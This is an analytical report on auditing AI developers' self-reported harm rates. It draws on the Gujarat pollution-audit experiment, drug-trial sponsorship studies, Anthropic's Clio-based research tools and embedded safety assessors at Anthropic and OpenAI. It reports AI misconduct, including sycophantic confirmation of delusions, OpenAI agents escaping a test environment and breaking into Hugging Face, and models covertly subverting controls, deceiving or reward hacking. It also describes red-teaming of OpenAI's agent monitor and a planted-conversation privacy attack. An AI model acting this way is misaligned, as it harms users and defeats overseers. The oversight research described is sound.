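About six months after the last audits, survey teams measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants that had been in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. For a common measure of organic waste in water, that is a difference of about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater gets no further treatment. Those plants averaged 191 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30.

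Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This matches how the regulator punished violations, which gave the worst polluters the most reason to clean up once audits were honest. Plants at more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or lost their electricity over 70% of the time, while those just above the limit faced such penalties less than 10% of the time.

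The size of the reduction is less certain than the drop in false reports. The estimate depends partly on a few plants in the old system with extremely high readings, and limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also bad.

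### Which change made the difference?

The experiment is often useful as an argument against letting companies hire their own auditors, but it changed more than who chose the auditor. Every plant in the new system was randomly assigned an auditor, who received a higher fixed fee from the central fund and whose measurements might be repeated. The sample was too small to test each change separately.

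The parts probably depended on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, a lenient auditor will keep getting work even with some outside checks. An assigned auditor can keep the higher fee and invent the readings, or take a bribe, if nobody repeats the measurements.

The evidence about individual parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution under that system jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, but nobody had randomised that change. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system when the colleges had recently checked their work, perhaps because they realised they could be checked again.

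Some audit firms worked under both systems, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when they worked under the new system, so the researchers could rule out that it had simply attracted more honest auditors. More money alone can't explain the difference either, since a firm could have spent its extra income on better work for all its clients.

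The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

### Drug trials and their sponsors

Medicine has far more data on who pays for research, but nobody assigned the sponsors at random. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviews 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to Sismondo's *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021).

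| Industry-sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 |

If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of 100 sponsored studies did. The result for harms comes from only four papers and is too uncertain to show whether companies understate harms.

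The Cochrane review concludes that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, and Sismondo, who co-wrote an earlier version, agrees. But the comparison can't establish this. A company will prefer to pay for trials of drugs it expects to work, which would produce better results without any distortion. It may also test its drug against a weak competitor. Sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks for flawed methods and did better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment).

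*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) came closer to isolating the sponsor's effect by comparing trials of the same drugs. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials that compared Effexor with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective against the same alternatives when its maker was involved. Most of this difference arose because trials that favoured the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. The difference was smaller among trials registered in advance.

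These results support Sterne's argument in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* (2013). He sees little evidence that companies run individual trials badly, and instead blames unpublished studies, selective reporting and the choice of comparison drug. Sismondo objects that companies usually design, analyse and write up the trials they fund, so "funding" covers many decisions. The Gujarat experiment has much the same difficulty, because the reform changed several things at once.

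Selective publication is another problem an honest auditor may not solve. About 30% of the plants in Gujarat submitted no audit in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that the dirtiest plants were among them under the old system. Similarly, an AI developer could estimate its rate of user distress every month, publish only the lowest figure and pass an audit of that figure.

### Applying the reform to AI harm rates

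Repeat measurement would in one way be easier with conversations than with smoke, because a second reviewer can read the same conversation as the first, while the colleges had to measure a different day's emissions. A regulator could also pick past conversations at random, when it would be too late for the developer to prepare for the check. Getting the conversations would be harder, because they are on the developer's servers and many are deeply private, whereas college staff could take their own samples at the chimney.

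Developers could also pay into a central fund that a regulator uses to pay assessors it has chosen. Random assignment may be less practical for AI than it was in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms could take the same samples. Probably far fewer organisations can assess a large AI developer, and each would need time to learn how the developer's systems work. For cases like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

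Accurate figures might not reduce harm the way they reduced pollution in Gujarat. The worst polluters there risked losing their electricity, but the Digital Services Act sets no maximum share of users in distress. An accurate rate would have to influence a developer through publicity, lawsuits or the concern of its own staff. False figures would also be harder to spot without a limit, because they would have no threshold to cluster just below.

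Particulate matter is also measured in physical units, so if an auditor reports 140 milligrams and a college measures 300, either someone has made a mistake or the smoke has changed. But two clinicians may both read a message carefully and still disagree about whether it shows suicidal intent. OpenAI's clinicians disagreed on roughly a quarter of the ChatGPT responses they rated, so paying assessors to match a second reviewer could reward them for guessing the reviewer's opinion.

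Clear definitions can help reviewers agree, but it matters who writes them. In Gujarat, neither the plants nor their auditors decided what counted as particulate matter or how much was allowed. If a developer's taxonomy leaves out people whom independent clinicians would consider at risk, an assessor using that taxonomy would leave them out too, even if the assessor were chosen by lottery and paid from a public fund. So would anyone sent to check the assessor's work.

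## Outside researchers studying Claude conversations

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups write their own questions about how people use its chatbot, Claude, so the developer did not write all the categories. But Claude answered the questions, and nobody read the conversations to check its answers.

### How Anthropic Insights works

The groups used Anthropic Insights, a tool that Anthropic had built for its own staff under the name Clio. In their 2024 paper *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain that the company wanted the tool because people tell Claude private things, reading conversations can distress reviewers, and there are far too many to read. They also admit that competition discourages AI companies from releasing data about their users, even when the public would benefit.

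Suppose a researcher wants to know what kind of advice people ask Claude for. Anthropic draws a random sample of conversations, and Claude reads each one and answers the researcher's question in a short summary that leaves out names and other identifying details. Software converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and groups answers with similar numbers into clusters. The tool drops any cluster that contains too few conversations or users. For each remaining cluster, Claude reads some of the answers and writes a title and a short description. A language model then checks the description for private information. The researcher receives only the descriptions and the number of conversations in each cluster. If the question is multiple choice, the tool skips the clustering and counts the answers.

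Open-ended questions can reveal problems that nobody thought to put in a harm taxonomy. Anthropic's staff used the tool to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, a pattern that is hard to see in any single conversation. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, the tool reproduced the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

### The disempowerment study

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?*, its own study of a possible harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that might lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act in ways they would regret. They call this disempowerment. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it.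 They also looked for four "amplifying factors", such as emotional attachment to Claude, which they expected to make disempowerment more likely.

They took 1,499,397 random conversations from consumer accounts between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 as showing no, mild, moderate or severe signs of each problem. The approximate rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

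| Category | Example of a severe case | Severe | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 245 |
| Value judgement distortion | User trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 |
| Action distortion | User hands Claude decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 |
| Vulnerability (amplifying factor) | User is in acute crisis | 1 in 330 | 1 in 55 |
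| Attachment (amplifying factor) | User's identity depends on Claude | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 450–500 |
| Reliance (amplifying factor) | User can't get through the day without Claude | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 450–500 |
| Authority projection (amplifying factor) | User submits to Claude as a master or god | 1 in 3,900 | 1 in 8,500 |

Sharma and colleagues emphasise in their abstract that severe disempowerment potential occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The rate is much higher with moderate cases included. Action distortion alone was moderate or severe in about 13,200 conversations, or 0.9% of the sample. Across all three kinds of distortion, the share is between 0.9% and 1.9%, depending on how many conversations show more than one kind. That range is 12 to 25 times the rate of severe reality distortion, the most common severe kind.

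Including software development conversations in the denominator also lowers the headline rate, because they made up about 40% of the total and disempowerment is rare in them. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the rate of moderate or severe disempowerment potential was about 8%, which is more relevant to someone who asks Claude whether to leave their husband.

### Checking the ratings

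To validate the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations in all seven categories, making 350 labels. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The paper's main text mentions only the second figure, which is a poor guide to the accuracy of the severe rates. For example, if a million conversations included 400 severe cases and 4,000 moderate ones, rating a tenth of the moderate cases as severe would raise the severe count from 400 to 800. All of those errors would still be within one level of the right answer.

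Fifty conversations are also far too few to measure specificity for events this rare. All were in English and came from users who had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. With only one labeller, there is no way to tell how often two people would have agreed.

The small model that first screened the conversations probably made the rates slightly too low. In a separate test, it discarded 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe in at least one category. But the test used Opus as the standard, so it could not detect cases that both models missed.

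The cluster descriptions also show some false positives. In many of the conversations flagged for authority projection, users had asked Claude to call *them* "Master", the reverse of what the category describes. One of the action distortion clusters contains about 50 cases of people asking Claude for complete news articles, often with instructions to evade software that detects AI writing. These people may be misleading their readers, but it is hard to see how Claude has disempowered them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers are imperfect and warn against treating the rates as precise.

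The detector, Opus, is also a Claude model. It was instructed to identify reality distortion using its best judgement of the scientific consensus, so it may miss a false claim confirmed by a Claude model that learned the same mistake in training. Claude also helped write the definitions. Its summaries of real conversations were used to suggest what the taxonomy should cover, and a researcher then answered its questions about borderline examples until the rules seemed clear.

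Sharma and colleagues published their full definitions and prompts, so others can apply them to different chatbots or have people relabel conversations by the same rules. OpenAI has not published its full definitions and prompts for its weekly rates.

The study also tried to count cases where disempowerment had occurred. It found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. Some users, for example, had sent a message that Claude drafted, then come back to say they regretted it. The count excludes users who never came back, and those who still believed Claude's false claim and didn't mention acting on it. Sharma and colleagues therefore consider these rates a likely lower bound, although they had only a handful of confirmed examples to test the detector on.

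Studying users directly avoids some of these limits. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* examined how the wellbeing of about 2,000 Claude users related to their use of AI. Wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude. This association can't show whether Claude made anyone feel better or worse.

### Why would a company publish an unflattering result?

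Some of the January findings were bad for Anthropic. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Training models to please users could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score responses during training, and found that it did not reliably discourage disempowering answers.

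They also found that disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. They used the same detector for the whole period, so a change of method can't explain the rise. But Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers had to use conversations that users had rated. The kind of conversation that people rate may have changed. Suppose 100 rated conversations include 50 complaints about basic mistakes and five disempowering exchanges. If better models reduce the complaints to 20 and nothing else changes, the disempowering share rises from 5% to about 7%.

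Anthropic could have kept all of this private. Publishing it is evidence against the simplest suspicion, that developers publish only what flatters them. It is weaker evidence that the rates are unbiased. Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful about safety, so it may gain more than its competitors from being candid. Reporting "disempowerment potential" also carries less legal risk than reporting how many users harmed themselves after Claude gave them bad advice. Outsiders don't know which other studies Anthropic has carried out but not published.

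### The 2026 pilot

Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that the analyses AI companies publish often address the companies' own questions rather than those of independent researchers. In its pilot, three outside groups therefore chose the questions: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models and has since placed staff inside Anthropic. Each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. As in the FDA's Sentinel system, the data stayed with their holder and only results were shared, but here the holder, Anthropic, also made the product.

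Anthropic chose all three partners and paid for running the studies. According to its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), it picked groups with expertise it lacked, but also groups it already knew and trusted to cope with the "rough edges" of a pilot. This arrangement is sensible for a first attempt, but a group that hopes to be invited back has some reason not to embarrass Anthropic.

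The contracts gave the researchers considerable protection. They explicitly allowed the researchers to publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic, and they limited Anthropic's review to four grounds: user privacy, information that might help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Accuracy is the broadest of these, since a company could use it to dispute a conclusion it disliked. Anthropic requested some corrections but says they concerned descriptions of how the tool works.

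The sample excluded all business customers and developers who connect their own software to Claude. It would therefore miss companion apps that other companies built on Claude, whose users might be more emotionally attached to the chatbot than most people are. Stanford and Oxford studied ordinary Claude chats, while METR studied Claude Code, a programming tool, and included only users who had agreed to let Anthropic train its models on their data.

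Anthropic's staff reviewed every cluster before the partners received any results. The staff shared most descriptions of misuse but withheld those that explained how users got around Claude's safeguards.

| Partner | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic told the partners why it had withheld each cluster, and it published the remaining data for anyone to use. The redactions are small and made for a good reason, but they leave outsiders without a reliable way to count how often the safeguards failed. The Oxford percentages also exclude one question whose answers Anthropic removed completely because it strongly suspected that poor wording had produced misleading clusters. Anthropic may well have been right, but readers can't check this from the published data.

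None of the early findings is a harm rate. Stanford found that in more than half of conversations, people delegated tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. The Oxford group found that people were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. METR's preliminary results suggest that newer models save programmers more time than older ones. Oxford and METR had not yet finished their reports when Anthropic announced the pilot in August.

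### When nobody can check the detector

The partners could choose their questions but not who answered them. Anthropic explains how badly this can go wrong in guidance it wrote for the partners and later published.

If a researcher asks what the assistant did wrong in each conversation, Claude will name a fault even where there is none worth mentioning. In a set of 1,000 conversations with 50 real errors, it would report 1,000. Anthropic's guidance gives the example of asking about each user's attitude to running. Claude might decide that someone who asked for book recommendations prefers sitting down and so dislikes running. Anthropic advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", and strongly recommends against drawing conclusions about harm from questions that don't allow one.

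Cluster descriptions also tend to "assume the worst". Anthropic wrote the original prompts to help its safety staff notice abuse, so they tell Claude to prefer descriptions that make harmful behaviour clear. Claude may therefore describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice" and agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". This bias makes Anthropic's product look worse than it is. It also gives the company a ready answer to any outsider who reports an alarming rate, since the guidance already warns that clusters can't show how common a harm is and recommends multiple-choice questions for measuring that.

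Anthropic's own researchers refine their questions over several weeks. The partners couldn't do that with Claude data, because each attempt would have needed another privacy review. Instead, they practised on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read and compare with the tool's answers. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic does, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories on Claude data.

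The restriction had the advantage of making the partners settle their wording before they saw any Claude data, as Baumann and colleagues recommend, so they couldn't keep rewording a question until they liked the result.

The tool's published accuracy is little evidence that the Oxford group's results are reliable, because Tamkin and colleagues tested it on the topics of conversations. Anthropic warns that their study did not validate questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which the Oxford group is studying. The link between Claude's warmth and users' positive mood might be real, but it could also appear because the same model rated both from the same conversation. A friendly tone could raise both ratings even if users felt no better. Human raters have the same weakness, so researchers often have different people rate each measure.

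METR had a better way to check its results. It asked Claude how long programming tasks would have taken without AI, and compared such estimates with actual times from an earlier study of software developers. The two were correlated, which is useful evidence, but estimates that were always twice the actual times would correlate perfectly with them.

For harm, the equivalent would be a set of Claude conversations that independent clinicians had labelled without seeing how Claude had classified them. The researchers could then correct the rate for the detector's errors. Without such a set, they can change the harm taxonomy but can't tell how well Claude applies it.

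### The Imperial College audit and CLIOPATRA

Researchers couldn't read the conversations, mainly for privacy reasons. Anthropic asked a group at Imperial College London to test whether even the cluster descriptions might reveal someone's identity. The testers had two weeks, the clusters that Anthropic planned to publish, and $1,000 of credit to use Claude. They connected one cluster to a popular open-source software project but failed to identify any user.

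Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that this test was too easy. The Imperial testers worked from published results, but a determined attacker could also plant conversations to try to make the tool reveal something about another user. Annamalai and colleagues tried this on their own copy of the system, using invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from WildChat. An attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could recover that person's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the attack's confident answers were almost always right. The automated privacy check failed to detect major leaks.

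Anthropic had considered planted conversations and judged the attack possible but impractical. It reveals the dates of a sample only after a study, and most planted conversations would never be selected. If a study randomly samples one in every 400 conversations, the attack will also usually fail because the victim's conversation isn't in the sample. The attack succeeded less often when the researchers analysed more conversations.

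Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and that some people already send chatbots huge numbers of automated messages. One of the three works at Google, a competitor of Anthropic, but that doesn't affect the logic of the objection. The pilot probably put few users, if any, at risk, but the objection will matter more if Anthropic opens the tool to many more researchers, as it hopes to.

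The obvious defences would make rare harms harder to study. After the audit, Anthropic decided to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a cluster. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a harm that occurs once in 10,000 will appear about 25 times. If the minimum is 50, the tool will drop that cluster or merge it with others, and the researcher may never learn that the harm exists. Annamalai and colleagues want formal guarantees, which mathematically limit how much the results can reveal about any one person. Such guarantees usually rely on adding random noise, which distorts small counts the most.

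### Conversations that users donate

Researchers can avoid depending on the developer if users give them conversations directly. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo describes the AI Observatory, a public platform that combines 24,521 conversations from seven earlier datasets. About 5,000 people agreed to share these conversations, which they had with 52 models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Anka Reuel, who co-leads the project, says "there is no independent source to corroborate" the companies' own reports. Her team can read every conversation, so it can check a detector's results in a way that Anthropic's partners could not.

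The collection is small for studying rare harms, and the conversations date from 2023 to 2025. Larger collections now exist. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) uses about 138,000 conversations donated by 300 people, who obtained their ChatGPT histories through their legal right to their own data. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analyses 3.4 million conversations from an American panel whose members shared their ChatGPT use for a year.

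If severe reality distortion occurred in these collections at the rate Anthropic found among Claude users, the collections would contain roughly the following numbers of cases.

| Collection | People | Conversations | Expected severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's December 2025 sample | Not given | 1.5 million | 1,140 |
| AI Observatory | 5,000 | 24,521 | 19 |
| *Bowling with ChatGPT* | 300 | 138,231 | 105 |
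| Rutgers University | 65,689 | 3.4 million | 2,600 |

The AI Observatory's 19 cases would be spread over 52 models, too few to draw conclusions about any one model. The 105 cases in *Bowling with ChatGPT* might come from two or three of its 300 participants. The Rutgers panel is large enough, and researchers could follow the same person for months, which Anthropic's separate random samples don't allow. But the panel's published figures on conversation subjects come from a language model that was given only the person's side of each conversation. To detect reality distortion, the model would also need ChatGPT's replies.

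Donated data can have their own bias because people decide whether to take part and sometimes what to share. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses 553 transcripts donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, two AI companion services, and warns that donors chose what to share. After the researchers removed fictional role-play and very short chats, 145 transcripts remained. People who are ashamed of their dependence on a chatbot may share nothing, which would make dependence look rarer than it is, while those who feel harmed by one may be especially keen to contribute, which would make harm look more common. Asking for complete histories, as *Bowling with ChatGPT* did, at least stops participants from picking their best or worst conversations.

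Two years before Anthropic's pilot, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit, recommended donation as one of several ways to get better data. CDT (2024) asked lawmakers to protect researchers who build tools that let users share their data, even if the AI company has not authorised the tools. It also wanted companies to publish summary statistics on sensitive uses such as health care, with advice from experts in those fields on what to include, and to develop technical ways of sharing chat logs with researchers. Anthropic's pilot falls somewhere between the last two ideas, since the researchers chose the statistics but never saw the logs.

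Another option is a clean room, a secure system in which approved researchers can read records but can't copy them. GSK offered something similar for the patient files from Study 329, and reading them was slow. Reviewing chatbot conversations would probably be even slower, because if Anthropic's rate is right, clinicians would have to read about 1,300 random conversations to find one severe case of reality distortion.

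Combining a clean room with consent would be more practical. Anthropic could ask a random sample of users for permission to show their conversations to outside clinicians, who would label all the conversations Claude had flagged and a random selection of the rest. The users who agreed would not be typical of all users, but their conversations would be with Claude, unlike those in WildChat.

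## Embedded assessors and proposed rights of access

The outside groups in Anthropic's pilot saw only summaries of what people wrote to Claude. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving other outsiders much more access. These embedded assessors work inside a company and can examine unreleased models, internal tests and monitoring records. They mostly investigate whether AI models might act against the people who build them. None of the assessments announced so far covers a published rate of harm to users, such as OpenAI's 0.15% for suicidal planning or intent. But anyone who wanted to check that rate from inside the company would have to negotiate similar terms of access.

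OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, hoped to work as an embedded evaluator itself. In September, after the break-in, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

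### METR at Anthropic

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees a place to work, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic can't veto them (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic can, however, require METR to remove some confidential details. It explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of what evaluators see could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training.

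Anthropic thinks evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. METR is funded by donations, and its *Updates* mentions commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money. But AI companies give METR free use of their models, and it needs their permission to do this kind of work. Anthropic also chose METR, whereas the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to plants at random.

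METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about models that automate AI research. Anthropic prepared changes, and METR updated its review to account for them.

In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers never intended. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the evidence was far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a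 higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought.

Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal report under older terms, without the new access. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it removed nothing. In November, METR published an assessment based on the new access. Anthropic had given up its veto over this assessment, but it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

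The November team saw far more internal data and so had far more confidential material to report, so the contrast doesn't mean that Anthropic had become more secretive. The team could still publish its main conclusions, and it had the right to say whether they depended on anything Anthropic had removed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

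In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for models that speed up AI research. A developer that could veto the review might have been tempted to withhold the second conclusion, which was awkward for Anthropic.

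Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, though. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence. Anyone who disagrees with how Le Noury and colleagues coded a patient in Study 329 can recode that patient from the data, but nobody outside Anthropic can do this with the evidence METR saw.

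### The four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The descriptions in the table come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Who sets the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | The agreement names four claims to test |
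| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards success | METR, within that one run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce, within the tests it gets to see |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mostly the needs of OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research planned to send six people for four months to test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that anyone monitoring a model's reasoning could detect it. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had recommended organising assessments around a developer's safety claims. This gives assessors something definite to confirm or refute, but they don't check claims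 the company never made, a weakness the approach shares with a company's harm taxonomy.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, such as an employee's mistaken account of what another team is doing. It also lets OpenAI delay or block a true statement that Apollo has no other way to prove. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

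Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That suggests Goodfire values its independence, but it might still sell itself to OpenAI one day, which makes it an odd choice of auditor.

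METR had tested OpenAI's safeguards before. In October, it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new ones. The exercise was somewhat like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, because the testers knew what they had done and could check whether the monitor detected it. The results don't show how often the monitor fails in ordinary use, because the testers were trying to make it fail.

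### Transluce's review of OpenAI's own tests

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the assignment closest to checking a harm rate. Its staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. In September, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had set out seven design questions about such agreements. Transluce has published enough of the terms of its agreement to answer all seven.

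| Design question | Transluce's terms |
|---|---|
| Scope | OpenAI's internal alignment tests for models after their initial training |
| Information gathering | Selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents and a handful of models, including their raw reasoning |
| Duration | Six weeks |
| Timing | From early December 2026, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Terms of engagement | No payment; OpenAI approves the staff |
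| Disclosure | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions |
| Escalation | OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and a safety committee |

OpenAI pays for computing power and provides devices and desks, but neither Transluce nor its staff accept payment. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These are sensible reasons to turn someone down, and a company should check people before giving them access to its unreleased models. But a company with this power could also reject a reviewer because it expected them to be difficult, and outsiders would have trouble telling which reason applied.

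Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is useful because readers will know about any refusals. If OpenAI showed Transluce only its ten best tests, readers would at least learn that Transluce had asked for the rest.

The strictest limit applies to models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will examine at least one, but can't publish any results about it. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public may therefore not learn of the worst problem if it turns up in an unreleased model. The committee can act on the report, but no regulator is listed as a recipient.

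Suppose OpenAI runs a test for deception on 10,000 transcripts and it flags 200, all correctly, for an apparent rate of 2%. Transluce then reads a random 500 of the other 9,800 and finds deception in five, or 1%. About 98 of the 9,800 are therefore probably deceptive, which puts the true rate near 3% and the test's sensitivity at about 67%. OpenAI has not published a sensitivity figure for the detector behind its weekly rates of user distress.

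Transluce's pilot probably won't supply it either. Its staff will read transcripts from training and testing, not from the public's conversations with ChatGPT. They might look at tests of how a model responds to a vulnerable user, since manipulation is one of their subjects, but they would learn little about how many such users there are.

### The dispute over "employee-like" access

OpenAI's terms disappointed many AI safety researchers. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. She says employees help assessors because "they tell you what you're missing." Apollo's staff can speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else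 approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI staff's Slack messages.

This criticism is strong because assessors would use the access to find what a company leaves out of the documents it provides. An assessor who reads only those documents can check whether they are consistent, but may never hear about a test that someone abandoned after an embarrassing result. Meta's internal documents revealed far more about its scam advertising than its official reports did, and many of them were the kind employees write to each other.

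Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but argues that they don't fulfil Altman's promise. OpenAI presents the pilots as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may well be meeting that pledge while retreating from Altman's stronger promise.

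OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, an OpenAI manager, wrote that the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims. OpenAI has reason to be careful, since anyone who can read everything an employee can read could leak it or have it stolen. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

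The disagreement grew once the work began. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's assignment. Apollo's research head, Alex Meinke, said that in OpenAI's view the work was limited to "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo may be unable to say whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. Apollo could complain publicly because its agreement lets it explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as an essential part of the deal.

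### How much access does an audit need?

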